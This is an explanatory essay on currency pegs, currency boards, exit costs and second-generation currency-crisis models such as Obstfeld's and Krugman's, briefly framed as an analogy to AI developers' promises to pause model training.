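# Currency pegs and currency boards as commitments that collapse, and what they show about AI pause promises

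## Pegs, currency boards and the reasons for promising a fixed rate

A currency peg is a government's promise to keep its currency at a stated rate against another currency, or within a stated band around that rate. Governments make the promise mainly to hold down inflation and to give traders and lenders an exchange rate they can plan around. Many governments have later broken the promise. Britain left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in September 1992, and Argentina gave up a rate fixed by law in January 2002, but Hong Kong has kept the peg it adopted in 1983.

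People now ask the same about AI developers, some of which have said they will stop or delay training or releasing a model if stated safety conditions are not met. Like a peg, such a pause promise comes from a party that will bear much of the burden of keeping it and can usually withdraw it.

### Keeping a peg from day to day

Denmark has pegged its currency since 1982, after several devaluations (reductions in the promised rate). SWI swissinfo.ch's *Geldcast Update* reports a target of 7.46038 kroner per euro, plus or minus 2.25%, so the krone may trade between about 7.29 and 7.63 to the euro.

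Danmarks Nationalbank's *Learn about monetary policy instruments* describes two ways the central bank can keep the krone there. The central bank can push the krone up by selling foreign currency from its reserves and buying kroner. Reserves are the foreign currency and other foreign assets that an authority can sell to support its own currency. The central bank can also raise the interest rate on kroner to give investors a reason to hold them. Buying kroner is normally the first response when the krone weakens, according to Danmarks Nationalbank (2014).

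A central bank can stop its currency from rising more easily than it can stop it from falling, so pegs usually break when the currency is under pressure to fall. To prevent a rise, the bank sells its own money, which it can create without limit. To prevent a fall, it needs foreign reserves to buy its currency, or interest rates high enough to persuade investors to keep holding it.

### From adjustable pegs to borrowed currencies

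Pegs differ in how hard they are to abandon. Under an adjustable peg, the softest kind, the government names a rate and keeps the right to change it. Under a band, the government commits to keeping the rate between two published limits and lets the market set it within them. The distinction is not sharp, since a wide band with a movable centre constrains a government very little. The International Monetary Fund counts both as soft pegs, in categories that Alphacast's *Grouped-Level* reproduces.

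A currency board is a much firmer commitment than an ordinary peg. It is a peg written into law, under which the authority issues domestic money only against foreign reserves and exchanges it at the fixed rate on demand. According to The SAGE Encyclopedia of Business Ethics and Society, the law of an orthodox board sets its reserves at 100% of its monetary liabilities or slightly more. Using another country's currency outright, which economists call dollarization when the currency is the US dollar, is the firmest commitment of all. A government that has done this has no currency of its own to devalue and would have to create one before it could leave.

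A currency board is easiest to understand from its balance sheet. The key quantity is the monetary base, which consists of notes and coins plus the balances that banks hold with the monetary authority to pay one another. Yam, in *A Modern Day Currency Board System*, written when he headed the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, says the central rule is that the base may change only when foreign reserves change by a corresponding amount at the fixed rate.

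Suppose a board holds reserves worth 105 and has issued a base of 100. Savers then move 10 units abroad. The board pays their banks foreign currency worth 10 and deducts 10 from the banks' balances.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign reserves | 105 | 95 |
| Notes and coins | 80 | 80 |
| Banks' balances with the board | 20 | 10 |
| Monetary base | 100 | 90 |
| The board's own capital | 5 | 5 |

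The banks have lost half the balances they use to settle payments, so they bid against one another for what remains, and the interest rate between banks jumps without any decision by the board. The higher rate makes it profitable to bring foreign currency back in, and the inflow rebuilds the monetary base. Yam says this works only within the limits of the peg's credibility. An investor who expects a devaluation may stay away at any ordinary interest rate. The higher rate also raises borrowing costs for everyone with debts in the domestic currency, including businesses and households with mortgages, and Yam warns that they will press the authorities for relief.

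A central bank with an adjustable peg could give that relief at once. After losing 10 in reserves, it could lend the banks 10 in new money, which would return the base to 100 and bring interest rates back down. But savers could then exchange the new money for more of the reserves. The law of a currency board forbids this lending, and that ban is the main reason a board is a harder commitment than an adjustable peg.

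The reserves back only the monetary base, not deposits at commercial banks. If the public in the example holds 500 in deposits, reserves of 95 cannot pay them all out. Banks can therefore fail even when the board can redeem all the money it has issued.

### What a fixed rate costs

Under either kind of peg, then, interest rates serve the exchange rate, and they cannot serve much else. Economists call this the trilemma: a country can have at most two of free movement of capital, a fixed exchange rate, and an interest-rate policy of its own. *A Tale of Two Trilemmas* proves it in two steps. Where capital moves freely, investors shift their money until they expect the same return at home and abroad:

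domestic interest rate = foreign interest rate + expected fall of the domestic currency

If the exchange rate is fixed and everyone believes it will stay fixed, the last term is zero, and the domestic interest rate must equal the foreign one. If a government tried to hold its interest rate at 3% while the other country paid 5%, savers would sell its currency for a safe gain of two percentage points, and its reserves would shrink until it gave in.

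Real pegs follow this logic only in part. The economists Klein and Shambaugh found that when the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by about 1.8 percentage points from 2004 to 2005, countries with a peg and open capital markets raised theirs by 0.9 points on average. Other countries did not follow in this way. The pegged countries therefore gave up much of their freedom to set interest rates, though half the American rise is well short of what the equation requires. Soft pegs fell between hard pegs and floating currencies. Temporary and narrow capital controls gave countries no extra freedom, while broad and long-standing ones did.

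The economist Hélène Rey objects that the trilemma makes floating look too good. Credit and asset prices rise and fall together across the world, partly in response to American policy, and she argues that a country can run its own monetary policy only if it manages capital flows, whatever its exchange rate does. Klein and Shambaugh reply that countries can face a common shock and still differ in how freely they can respond to it, and that floating countries keep more of that freedom. Their interest-rate data support this reply but do not measure how much the freedom helps a country during a worldwide credit boom, which is closer to Rey's point.

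Either way, a country with a peg gives up setting interest rates to suit its own economy. Danmarks Nationalbank says it sets policy solely to keep the krone stable and takes no account of the Danish business cycle. If the anchor country raises interest rates while the pegging country is in recession, the pegging country has to raise its own too.

### Why a government would tie its own hands

The usual explanation for promising a fixed rate despite that drawback begins with a weakness in ordinary promises. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policymaker who always does what is best in the present situation can end up with worse results than one bound by a rule. In their example, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, and says it will not pay for dams. But people know that once the houses are there, protecting them will be the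 government's best choice, so they build, and the government builds the dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best when the government announces it is no longer best when it has to be carried out.

Inflation works the same way. A government that has promised low inflation can gain by breaking its word, because prices that rise faster than people expected when they agreed their wages lower unemployment for a while, and also shrink the real value of public debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, write the government's cost in a given year as

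z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures the harm inflation does, and b is the value of each point of surprise inflation. Suppose a = 1 and b = 4, with inflation in percent. If people believe a promise of zero inflation and the government keeps it, the loss is 0. If they believe it and the government produces 4% instead, the loss is 8 − 16 = −8, the lowest it can reach by breaking the promise. But people can work this out too, so they expect 4% from the start. Inflation of 4% then surprises no one, and the loss is 8. Delivering zero would be worse for the government, because inflation below what people expected would raise the loss to 16.

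Reputation partly solves this problem. If people respond to a breach by expecting 4% inflation for one year before trusting the government again, cheating gains the government 8 today and loses it 8 next year. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that loss is worth about 7.3 today, so the government cheats and nobody believes a promise of zero inflation. A promise of 0.2% would just hold on the same assumptions, because a slightly higher target reduces the gain from cheating by more than it reduces the penalty. This illustrates Barro and Gordon's general result that reputation can support a rule somewhat weaker than the ideal one, and that the rule has to be weaker the less the government cares about the future.

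A government with a poor record may therefore look for something stronger than its own word. It can hand monetary policy to an independent central bank or peg to the currency of a country with a better record. Bernhard, Broz and Clark note in *The Political Economy of Monetary Institutions* that prominent arguments treat these as two solutions to the same problem. Giavazzi and Pagano argue in *The Advantages of Tying One's Hands* that inflation-prone countries submitted to the European Monetary System, which linked its members' exchange rates, because membership brought their policymakers potentially large gains in credibility. A peg is also easier to monitor, since anyone can check an exchange rate at any hour, whereas inflation figures come late and governments can always find an excuse for them.

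Pegs seem to bring real gains. *Gains from Commitment* (Arvai and Duque Gabriel, 2024) covers 170 economies from 1950 to 2019, with 282 cases of a country adopting a peg. Inflation fell afterwards and became steadier, growth rose, and countries with less credible central banks gained more. However, countries tended to peg after a spell of high inflation and low growth, and some of them would have recovered anyway. The study weights its comparisons to correct for this, which helps to the extent that its variables (past inflation, past growth and estimated credibility) capture why countries chose to peg. It does not account for reforms made alongside the peg.

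Its theoretical part, however, shows that if the peg can collapse at any time, firms foresee the collapse and raise prices in advance, so the gain in lower inflation disappears. The peg becomes believable when abandoning it would be damaging.

A peg does not seem to remove the temptation to cheat, because a government that would have broken a promise about inflation has much the same reasons to break one about the exchange rate. The peg can add an exit cost, which is whatever the government loses by breaking the promise, whether in reputation, law, politics or damaged contracts. In the crisis models that Michalski calls second-generation in *Currency crises*, the government weighs this cost against the cost of keeping the peg.

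### Reading credibility from interest rates

Investors trade every day on whether they expect the government to keep the peg. Under the equation behind the trilemma, the gap between domestic and foreign interest rates gives an estimate of how far they expect the currency to fall.

Suppose one-year deposits pay 8% in the pegged currency and 5% in the anchor currency. Investors who are willing to hold either must expect the pegged currency to lose about 3% against the anchor over the year. If they think a devaluation would be 15%, they put its probability at about one in five, since 0.20 × 15 = 3. If they saw the same one-in-five chance within a single month, they would need an extra 3% for that month, or about 36 percentage points at an annual rate. This is why short-term interest rates can reach extreme levels in the last days of a peg.

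The measure is rough. The gap gives only the product of probability and size, so a small chance of a large devaluation looks the same as a large chance of a small one. Investors may also want an extra return for bearing the risk, which makes the expected fall look bigger than it is. A currency can also lose value within its band without any breach of the promise. Svensson deals with this last problem in *The Simplest Test of Target Zone Credibility* by calculating the most an investor could gain or lose if the band held. With the krone in the middle of its band, the largest loss is about 2.25%. If one-year interest rates in Denmark were much more than 2.25 points above those in the euro area, that would suggest investors doubted the band itself.

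Doubt about a peg is expensive even when it is mistaken, because the authority has to pay higher interest rates, or let borrowers pay them, for as long as the doubt lasts. Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff argued in *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* (1995) that the authorities of industrialized countries easily have the resources to defeat virtually any speculative attack (mass selling of a currency by people who expect the peg to break). But if markets do not believe that the authorities will use those resources, the defence can do great damage to the rest of the economy.

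## Crisis models in which the government weighs the cost of keeping the peg

Obstfeld and Rogoff's view that a government may give up a peg it can afford to defend differs from the earliest models of currency crises. In those models, which economists call the first generation, a peg ends because the government runs out of reserves. In second-generation models, the government could keep the peg but decides that doing so is not worthwhile.

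### Pegs that run out of reserves

*A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Krugman, 1979) describes the standard crisis as a slow loss of reserves followed by a sudden attack that takes the rest, generally well before the slow loss would have used them up. In the model, the government covers a budget deficit by having the central bank create money. People want to hold only a limited amount of domestic money at the fixed exchange rate, so they exchange the surplus for the central bank's foreign currency, and reserves fall by as much as the bank prints.

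A made-up example shows why speculators attack before the reserves run out. Suppose people want to hold a monetary base of 100 while the peg lasts, but only 80 once it ends, because money printing will then cause inflation. If speculators buy up the reserves when 30 are left, the base shrinks to 70, less than people want, so the currency rises and the speculators lose money. If they wait until 10 are left, the base shrinks only to 90, more than people want, and the price of foreign currency jumps by 12.5% overnight. Anyone who sees that jump coming will buy a day earlier, and others will try to buy before them. The attack therefore happens when reserves are exactly 20, the only level at which it brings no sudden gain or loss.

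Robert Flood and Peter Garber restated this in 1984 using a shadow exchange rate, the rate at which the currency would trade if speculators already held all the reserves. Speculators attack when the shadow rate reaches the pegged rate. In this version the central bank prints money at an uneven pace, so nobody knows the date of the attack in advance, and interest rates rise as the reserves shrink.

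In earlier crisis models, the government prints money at its own pace whatever the markets do, and automatically drops the peg when its reserves hit a floor. In *The Logic of Currency Crises*, Obstfeld (1994) argued that these models explain little about the European crises of 1992 and 1993, of which sterling's is the best known, because governments with access to world capital markets can borrow more reserves.

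His main example is Sweden, which had pegged the krona to the ECU, a basket of European currencies, in May 1991. Swedish reserves had not been trending down before the crisis. When speculators attacked in August and September 1992, the authorities borrowed foreign currency, and by 16 September the central bank had raised its overnight lending rate to 500% a year. The attack failed, interest rates came down and reserves recovered. When speculators attacked again in November, the central bank raised rates only a little, sold foreign currency worth more than 160 billion kronor in six days, and let the krona float on 19 November.

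On paper, Sweden's reserves were then close to zero, as Krugman's model would predict. Obstfeld attributes this to bookkeeping. Sweden's National Debt Office had borrowed foreign currency for the central bank to use, and with that debt subtracted, the country's reserves were arguably already below zero. So zero was not a lower limit, and the government could presumably have borrowed more.

But the government had become less willing to defend the peg. Unemployment, which averaged 2.4% from 1982 to 1991, reached 5.3% in 1992. The budget had gone from surplus to a deficit of 7.1% of GDP, and the banks could not withstand high interest rates for long. Sweden had kept the peg partly to show it was fit to join the European Community. That reason weakened when Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty on closer union in June, and again when Britain and Italy left the Exchange Rate Mechanism in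 September. By November the government had already endured a great deal of pain and had less to gain from continuing to defend the peg.

### The decision to devalue

In *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1986), Obstfeld had shown that even a peg that could last forever may break down because people expect it to. He assumed the government's response to an attack in that paper, but derived it from the government's aims in the 1994 paper.

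Each period in the model has three steps. Workers and firms first agree on wages, and add whatever devaluation they expect, since a devaluation raises prices. Then something happens to output, such as a fall in foreign demand. Last, the government decides whether to devalue. A devaluation at that point makes labour cheaper, because wages cannot change until the next period, and so it raises output. The government's loss is

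L = (θ/2)d² + ½[α(e − d) + u + k]² + C

where d is the devaluation, e is the devaluation people allowed for in their wages, and u is the blow to output. The government would like output to be higher than normal by k. α measures how strongly output responds to wage costs, and θ how much the government dislikes inflation. C is the exit cost, which the government pays only if it changes the rate.

The term in square brackets is how far output falls short of what the government wants. Doubt about the peg is represented by e, the devaluation that people expect. If they expect a devaluation and none comes, wages are too high for the exchange rate, firms lose customers, and the shortfall grows by αe, even if the government never intended to devalue.

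A simplified case, which is only an illustration, makes the decision easier to follow. Let everyone know the shortfall in advance and call it the pressure, p. Give output and inflation equal weight. The loss is then

(p + e − d)² + d², plus C if d is not zero

A government that keeps the peg sets d at zero and loses (p + e)². If it breaks the peg, each bit of devaluation reduces the shortfall but adds to inflation, and with equal weights it does best to go halfway, so d = (p + e)/2. Its loss is then (p + e)²/2 + C. Comparing the two, it breaks the peg when

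(p + e)²/2 > C

If nobody expects a devaluation, e is zero, and the government gains by breaking the peg when p²/2 exceeds C. If everybody expects one, they will keep revising their forecast until it matches the devaluation the government would choose. The two match at e = p, because the government then chooses d = (p + p)/2 = p. In that case, it gains by breaking the peg when 2p² exceeds C.

With an exit cost of 1.5, the peg is safe when pressure is below 0.87 and certain to break when pressure is above 1.73. Between those values, its survival depends on whether people trust it. The table gives the government's loss at three levels of pressure.

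| Pressure | Trusted peg: keep | Trusted peg: break | Doubted peg: keep | Doubted peg: break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.63 | 1.00 | 2.00 | Peg survives |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.50 | Depends on expectations |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 16.00 | 9.50 | Peg breaks |

The middle row falls in what economists call the zone of multiple equilibria, where the peg survives if people expect it to and breaks if they don't. At a pressure of 1, a government that people trust keeps the peg and loses 1, while one they doubt devalues and loses 3.5. The doubted government gains nothing from the extra loss, because wages have already risen by the full amount of the devaluation, leaving output as far below target as before. It would promise to keep the peg if people would believe it, but once they have set their wages in expectation of a devaluation, keeping the peg is worse than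 devaluing.

The deeper a peg is in the zone, the less doubt it takes to break it. At a pressure of 1, the government abandons the peg once expected devaluation passes 0.73. It would then devalue by about 0.87, so people have to think a devaluation is around 85% likely before their expectation causes one. At a pressure of 1.5, they only have to think it is 27% likely.

In this model, the exit cost is fixed, while the loss from keeping the peg grows with pressure and doubt. An exit cost that looks overwhelming when the government announces the peg may be too small in a deep recession, and no fixed amount is large enough for every recession. How large it should be is a separate question, because a very high exit cost also hurts a government that has good reason to leave. The figures 0.87 and 1.73 come from squaring the losses, which makes each extra point of unemployment or inflation hurt more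 than the one before. That assumption seems reasonable, but the figures are not estimates for any real country.

In practice the exit cost can also fall. If it drops from 1.5 to 0.5 in the example, the thresholds move to 0.5 and 1, and a country with a pressure of 0.8 goes from safe to vulnerable with no change in its economy. Obstfeld suggests that the Danish vote may have lowered the exit cost for several countries at once, by making it less embarrassing to leave a European peg.

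In Obstfeld's full model, nobody knows the pressure in advance, but two outcomes are still possible. In his numerical example, a shock changes output by anything from −3% to 3%, with every value equally likely, and the government wants output to be 1% above normal. If people expect it to devalue only when a shock cuts output by more than 0.99%, it devalues in about a third of all periods, and expected devaluation averages 1.23%. If people expect it to devalue unless a shock raises output by at least 2.34%, it devalues in roughly nine periods out of ten, and expected devaluation is several times as high. The economy, the government and the cost of leaving the peg are the same in both cases. Obstfeld chose a government that accommodates wage rises rather readily, but he reports that more complicated patterns of shocks give the same result with much firmer governments.

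The model does not explain why people move from trust to doubt on one day rather than another. Obstfeld admits this, and asks why Black Wednesday, the day sterling fell, was not Black Tuesday. Later work on how speculators coordinate addressed that problem.

### Debt and other channels

Doubt can make a peg harder to keep through public debt as well as through wages. In a second model in the 1994 paper, the government has to refinance debt in its own currency this year and repay it next year. It can raise the money through taxes, or it can devalue, which pushes up prices and reduces the real value of the debt. Both do harm, which increases with the size of the tax or devaluation.

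Suppose the government must refinance a debt of 100 and interest rates abroad are 5%. Lenders who trust the peg charge 5%, so the government will owe 105. Lenders who expect the currency to lose 16% of its value charge 25%, because 84% of 125 is 105. At 25%, the government can either keep the peg and collect 125 from taxpayers, or devalue as expected and repay the equivalent of 105. If the extra 20 needed to keep the peg outweighs the exit cost, the government devalues, as the lenders expected. The lenders earn no more than they would have on a trusted peg and taxpayers owe no less, but the country bears the exit cost and has inflation as well.

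Doubt about the peg raises the cost only of debt that the government has to refinance while the doubt lasts, so long-term debt gives some protection. Obstfeld adds that the government also needs enough income each period to cover its other payments, or it will have to borrow at the higher rate anyway. A government can also protect itself by borrowing in foreign currency, because a devaluation cannot shrink that debt and lenders need no compensation for the risk of one. But it has to borrow a large amount this way. A small amount reduces the domestic debt that can be inflated away without removing the temptation to devalue, so if lenders come to doubt the peg, the devaluation is bigger than it would have been. Obstfeld thinks the model captures part of what happened to Italy in September 1992, when the government had a huge debt at floating interest rates and turned to its central bank for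 cash.

Mexico's experience suggests that foreign-currency debt can also go wrong on a large scale if it is short-term. The economist Timothy Kehoe describes it in a comment published with Krugman's *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* (1996). During 1994 the Mexican government replaced much of its peso debt with short-term bonds indexed to the dollar. These protected investors against a devaluation, but the government had to find new buyers every few months. After it devalued in December, investors feared that it would not pay in full. At three auctions in the following weeks it offered bonds worth $1.5 billion and sold $143 million. Kehoe sees this too as a self-fulfilling crisis, driven by fear of default.

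Obstfeld mentions that high interest rates can also do harm through banks, company balance sheets and mortgages. Krugman (1999), in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises*, argued that the emerging-market crises of 1997 and 1998 called for a third generation of models, which economists built around weak banks and companies whose foreign debts become harder to repay as the currency falls. Obstfeld's own work kept its focus on unemployment, and his next paper, *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (1995), uses a model in which high unemployment may bring on the crisis.

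### Krugman's objection: a worsening economy sets the date

If speculators can bring down a peg that would otherwise have lasted, they seem to be causing the damage more than exposing an existing problem, and governments have a better case for restricting capital flows. Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz concluded in 1995 that fixed rates could not be combined with free movement of capital, short of a full monetary union. Krugman wrote his 1996 paper to temper enthusiasm for these ideas. He agreed with Obstfeld that governments weigh the costs of keeping a peg, but did not accept that this makes the date of a crisis arbitrary.

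Krugman's own first-generation model also seems to have a zone of multiple equilibria if one looks at a single day. In the example with a base of 100, any reserves below 20 would vanish at once if people expected a collapse, and would last a while longer if they did not. But nobody calls that crisis self-fulfilling, because speculators know the reserves must run out and will not wait. He argues that a second-generation crisis works the same way if the economy is steadily getting worse.

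Krugman assumes that the government loses most from the devaluation that investors expect next month, because that expectation raises interest rates now. If the thresholds are again 0.87 and 1.73 and pressure rises by 0.1 a month, the peg breaks once pressure reaches 1.8, however much people trust it. Investors know this a month earlier, at 1.7, so they demand high interest rates and the government gives up at once. But investors can also foresee the collapse at 1.7, so the peg breaks at 1.6, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month until pressure is so low that the government would hold on even against a certain attack. The peg therefore breaks at 0.9, in the first month in which an attack can succeed, although its survival had seemed to depend on expectations for the nine months from 0.9 to 1.7.

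Krugman lists several things that can worsen in this way: inflation that stays above that of trading partners, families running down their savings during long unemployment, growing foreign and domestic debts, and a government losing its majority or approaching an election.

Deterioration is rarely certain to continue, and Krugman allows for that. If the economy may either improve or deteriorate, the zone shrinks but does not vanish. With an even chance of deterioration each month, the zone in the example would run from 0.87 to about 1.15, instead of 0.87 to 1.73. He also considers investors who do not know how large the government's exit cost is. They attack as soon as a government with a low exit cost would give in. If the government holds out, they learn that its exit cost is high and leave it alone until conditions get worse. Sweden in 1992 looks like this, with a failed attack in September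 and a successful one in November. On this reading, investors tested the government and then waited, though an observer might take the second attack for a change of mood. Large speculators might narrow the zone further, since anyone big enough to start a run could bet against the currency first and then start one.

Krugman looked at five countries whose currencies came under attack in 1992 and 1993: Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Sweden. All were in recession with low or falling inflation and would have benefited from lower interest rates. Their pegs kept them from cutting rates because Germany was holding its own rates high to contain inflation after reunification. Conditions were getting worse, and several economists had predicted a crisis.

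### The replies

Kehoe's comment shows how much Krugman's result depends on timing. In Obstfeld's wage model, the government is hurt by what people expected today's exchange rate to be when they set their wages, not by what they now expect for next month. A devaluation that is certain next month therefore doesn't affect today's decision, and the backward reasoning never starts. Kehoe also tried a model in which both kinds of expectation count. If all the weights are equal and the exit cost is set to keep the upper threshold at 1.73, the zone runs from 0.58 to 1.73, and a certain collapse next month narrows it to between 0.58 and 0.87 without eliminating it. Krugman had noted the difference in a footnote and thought such details were unlikely to overturn his conclusions, but they seem to matter more than that. His argument is strong when doubts about the peg do immediate harm through current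 interest rates, and weak when the harm comes through wages already agreed.

In his comment, Obstfeld accuses Krugman of attacking a straw man. Second-generation models do not put every peg at risk, since a strong enough economy rules out a crisis and a weak enough one makes it certain. He compares the countries in between to a bank that could eventually pay all its debts, but not if every depositor withdrew at once. He also objects to treating the worsening trend as if it came from outside. If unions expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages, and if lenders expect one, the debt grows faster. Past doubts therefore help determine today's pressure on the peg, and the economy need not have a single path of decline or a single possible crisis date.

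Obstfeld's best case is France. Speculators forced the members of the Exchange Rate Mechanism to widen its bands in August 1993, which left France free to devalue. The franc dropped below its old floor for a time, but over the next two years it stayed close to its old value against the mark, as did the Belgian and Danish currencies. If the French economy had made devaluation inevitable, the government would presumably have devalued then. Conditions may have improved unexpectedly after the attack, but Obstfeld answers that such an improvement was always possible, and that this possibility makes a crisis avoidable. He agrees with Krugman that devaluation was coming in Italy, which had a large debt and an overvalued currency.

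Interest rates are hard for both Obstfeld and Krugman to explain. If investors could see a collapse coming, they should have demanded more and more interest to hold the weak currencies, but they did not do so until the summer of 1992. Obstfeld calculates that a German investor who kept money in one-month krona deposits from June 1991 to December 1992 lost 0.12% a year in marks, while mark deposits paid 9.73%. He takes such figures as a sign that the crisis was a surprise, set off by a shift in expectations. But Krugman points out that if a peg can break at any moment, investors should demand extra interest for that risk too, unless such shifts are very rare. Krugman suspects that investors were short-sighted, and concedes that this would seriously undermine every current model, including his own. It probably undermines his more, because an investor who has not noticed a recession is unlikely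 to reason backwards from a collapse many months away.

Peter Garber, who had helped to build the first-generation models, doubted that any data could settle the matter. If a government cuts interest rates after an attack breaks its peg, it may have done so only because the peg was already gone, or it may have been going to cut them anyway, and investors guessed this. The record looks the same in both cases. Garber also thought that the first-generation models could explain 1992 after all. Weak-currency countries in the Exchange Rate Mechanism depended on loans from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, which had reasons to limit its lending, and those limits acted as the floor under reserves. This argument is more persuasive for members of the mechanism than for Sweden, which was outside it.

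By the end of the exchange, Krugman and Obstfeld disagreed more about how wide the zone of multiple equilibria is than about whether it exists. Krugman explained that he had written the paper after hearing people say that any fixed rate could fall to speculators, however responsible the government, a view Obstfeld had never held. Later models kept a role for both fundamentals and self-fulfilling beliefs. *On the Fundamentals of Self-Fulfilling Speculative Attacks* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo, 2000) proposes a model of joint banking and currency crises in which fundamentals determine whether a crisis will happen, but self-fulfilling beliefs still play a crucial part.

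## How costly breaking the promise should be

A higher exit cost protects a peg against doubt, but making it as high as possible has a drawback. In the simplified case from the crisis models, the government breaks the peg when (p + e)²/2 exceeds the exit cost C, where p is the pressure on the peg and e is the devaluation that people expect. Raising C from 1.5 to 4 makes the peg safe up to a pressure of 1.41 instead of 0.87, so doubt alone can no longer force a country with a pressure of 1.2 off its peg. But the peg is now certain to break only above 2.83 instead of 1.73, so a government may keep it under pressure that would previously have forced it off.

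The higher exit cost does harm when pressure is greater. At a pressure of 2.5, with nobody expecting a devaluation, the government now keeps the peg and loses 6.25. With the lower exit cost it would have devalued and lost 4.63, and a government free to adjust would have lost 3.13. At a pressure of 3, the government still breaks the peg and loses 8.5, compared with 6 under the lower exit cost. Raising the exit cost therefore makes the government break its promise less often, but increases its losses both when it keeps the promise under high pressure and when it breaks it.

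Governments seem aware of this. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) give the cost of going back on a strong commitment as a key reason why policymakers avoid making one. In *Perspectives on the Recent Currency Crisis Literature*, Flood and Marion (1998) likewise look for the best degree of commitment to a fixed rate, given that the government also has other goals.

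### Rules with a way out

In 1989 Robert Flood and Peter Isard studied a compromise in which the government follows a simple rule in ordinary times and acts freely when something extreme happens. The provision that lets a promiser leave the rule in stated circumstances is called an escape clause, and it may be written down or merely understood.

An escape clause can help because a devaluation does more good in some years than in others. People expect routine devaluations and set wages accordingly, so these devaluations cause inflation and little else. People cannot fully account for a rare, severe shock in advance, so a devaluation in response to one does raise output.

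Suppose pressure is 1 in nine years out of ten and 4 in the tenth, and people agree on wages before they know which kind of year it will be. The table uses the same loss as before, (p + e − d)² + d², where d is the devaluation, but leaves out the exit cost for now.

| Policy | Expected devaluation | Loss in an ordinary year | Loss in a bad year | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never devalue | 0 | 1.00 | 16.00 | 2.50 |
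| Full discretion | 1.30 | 2.65 | 14.05 | 3.79 |
| Devalue only in bad years | 0.21 | 1.47 | 8.86 | 2.21 |

The escape clause does slightly worse than an unbreakable peg in ordinary years, because people set higher wages to allow for the one-in-ten chance of a devaluation. It does much better in bad years and has the lowest average loss.

The government still needs a reason to use the clause only in bad years. If people expect it to do so, devaluing would save it 0.73 in an ordinary year and 8.86 in a bad one. With any exit cost between those figures, it will devalue only in bad years.

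Suzanne Lohmann reached a similar result for central banks in 1992. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can dismiss the banker at a cost. After a small shock, dismissal would cost the government more than it gained, so the banker can ignore its wishes. After a large enough shock, dismissal would be worth the cost, so the banker gives way just enough to avoid it. The best cost is above zero, because a banker whom the government could dismiss at no cost would have no independence. It is also finite, because a banker whom the government could never dismiss would keep policy tight through a disaster. Lohmann's government never incurs the cost, because the banker yields first, whereas a government that breaks a peg does incur it.

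Who bears the exit cost therefore matters. If the whole country bears it, an exit cost of 1.5 raises the average loss in the example from 2.21 to 2.36, which is still better than never devaluing. An exit cost of 4 raises it to 2.61, which is worse than never devaluing. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1991, final version 1997), Obstfeld concludes that the penalty has to fall on the policymaker without hurting everyone else. His example is a salary cut, with the money returned to the government's budget. Political embarrassment comes fairly close to this, but when the exit cost consists of damaged contracts, as with Argentina's dollar contracts, the public bears much of it.

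### How an escape clause can create doubt

Obstfeld mainly wanted to warn that even a well-chosen exit cost may not produce the intended behaviour. In the example, with an exit cost of 1.5, the government keeps the peg in ordinary years if people expect it to. But if people expect it to devalue every year, they build an expected devaluation of 1.30 into their wages, and devaluing in an ordinary year then saves the government 2.65 instead of 0.73. That is more than the exit cost, so the government devalues every year. If the country bears the exit cost, the average loss is about 5.3, much worse than under full discretion, where inflation is the same but there is no exit cost.

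An unbreakable peg does not have this problem, because nobody has reason to expect a devaluation. The clause creates a zone of multiple equilibria by allowing an exit. An exit cost of 4 would remove the bad outcome in the example, since the 2.65 would no longer be enough to justify devaluing in an ordinary year. But that same cost made the clause worse than an unbreakable peg when the whole country had to bear it.

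Obstfeld worked through four cases in a fuller model, where shocks can take any value within a range and small ones are more common than large ones. In each case he set the exit cost that should produce the best possible escape clause, then looked for other outcomes the same cost allowed. The cases differ in how strongly the government is tempted to raise employment above its normal level, and in how much of a shortfall it offsets by devaluing once free to do so. He measured each loss against a government that could bind itself to the ideal policy. A loss of 26%, for instance, means shocks would have to be 26% more variable to do that government the same harm.

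| Temptation | Share of shortfall offset | Loss with an unbreakable peg | Loss if the clause works as intended | Loss in other possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 50% | 41% | 26% | None |
| Lower | 90% | 216% | 137% | 150% |
| Twice as high | 90% | 216% | 190% | 265% |
| Twice as high | 75% | 100% | 87% | 240% or 329% |

Only the first case is free of the problem. In the second, even the unintended outcome is better than an unbreakable peg. In the last two, a government that chose the unbreakable peg would give up a modest gain but avoid the risk of a much larger loss. The fourth case surprised Obstfeld, because a government less inclined to offset shortfalls might seem safer to trust with an escape clause. In that case, if the clause works as intended, the chance of a devaluation is about 13% per period. In the worst outcome, the government devalues almost every period, and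 inflation is nearly as high as it would be with no peg.

To see which case is most realistic, Obstfeld imagined a government willing to accept three years of unemployment two percentage points above normal to lower inflation permanently from 1% to zero. Most people would call such a government tough on inflation, yet it would offset about 74% of a shortfall, close to the fourth case. The estimate is rough, because the same behaviour implies about 50% if the government is also tempted to push employment above normal.

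Doubt can also keep unemployment high for years without causing a devaluation, and Obstfeld thought Italy was probably an example. In 1989 its unemployment rate was 12.0%, against a European Community average of 9.6%, and its unit labour costs rose by 6.3%, against 2.6%. Its three-month treasury bills paid 12.7%, while the comparable German interbank rate was 7.1%. He acknowledged that Italy's large public debt may have been part of the reason.

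Obstfeld also considered penalties that vary with the size of the devaluation. These would help only if their designers knew the structure of the economy in great detail, and he thought nobody did. The same ignorance makes it hard to choose even a single fixed exit cost.

### When toughness lowers belief in the peg

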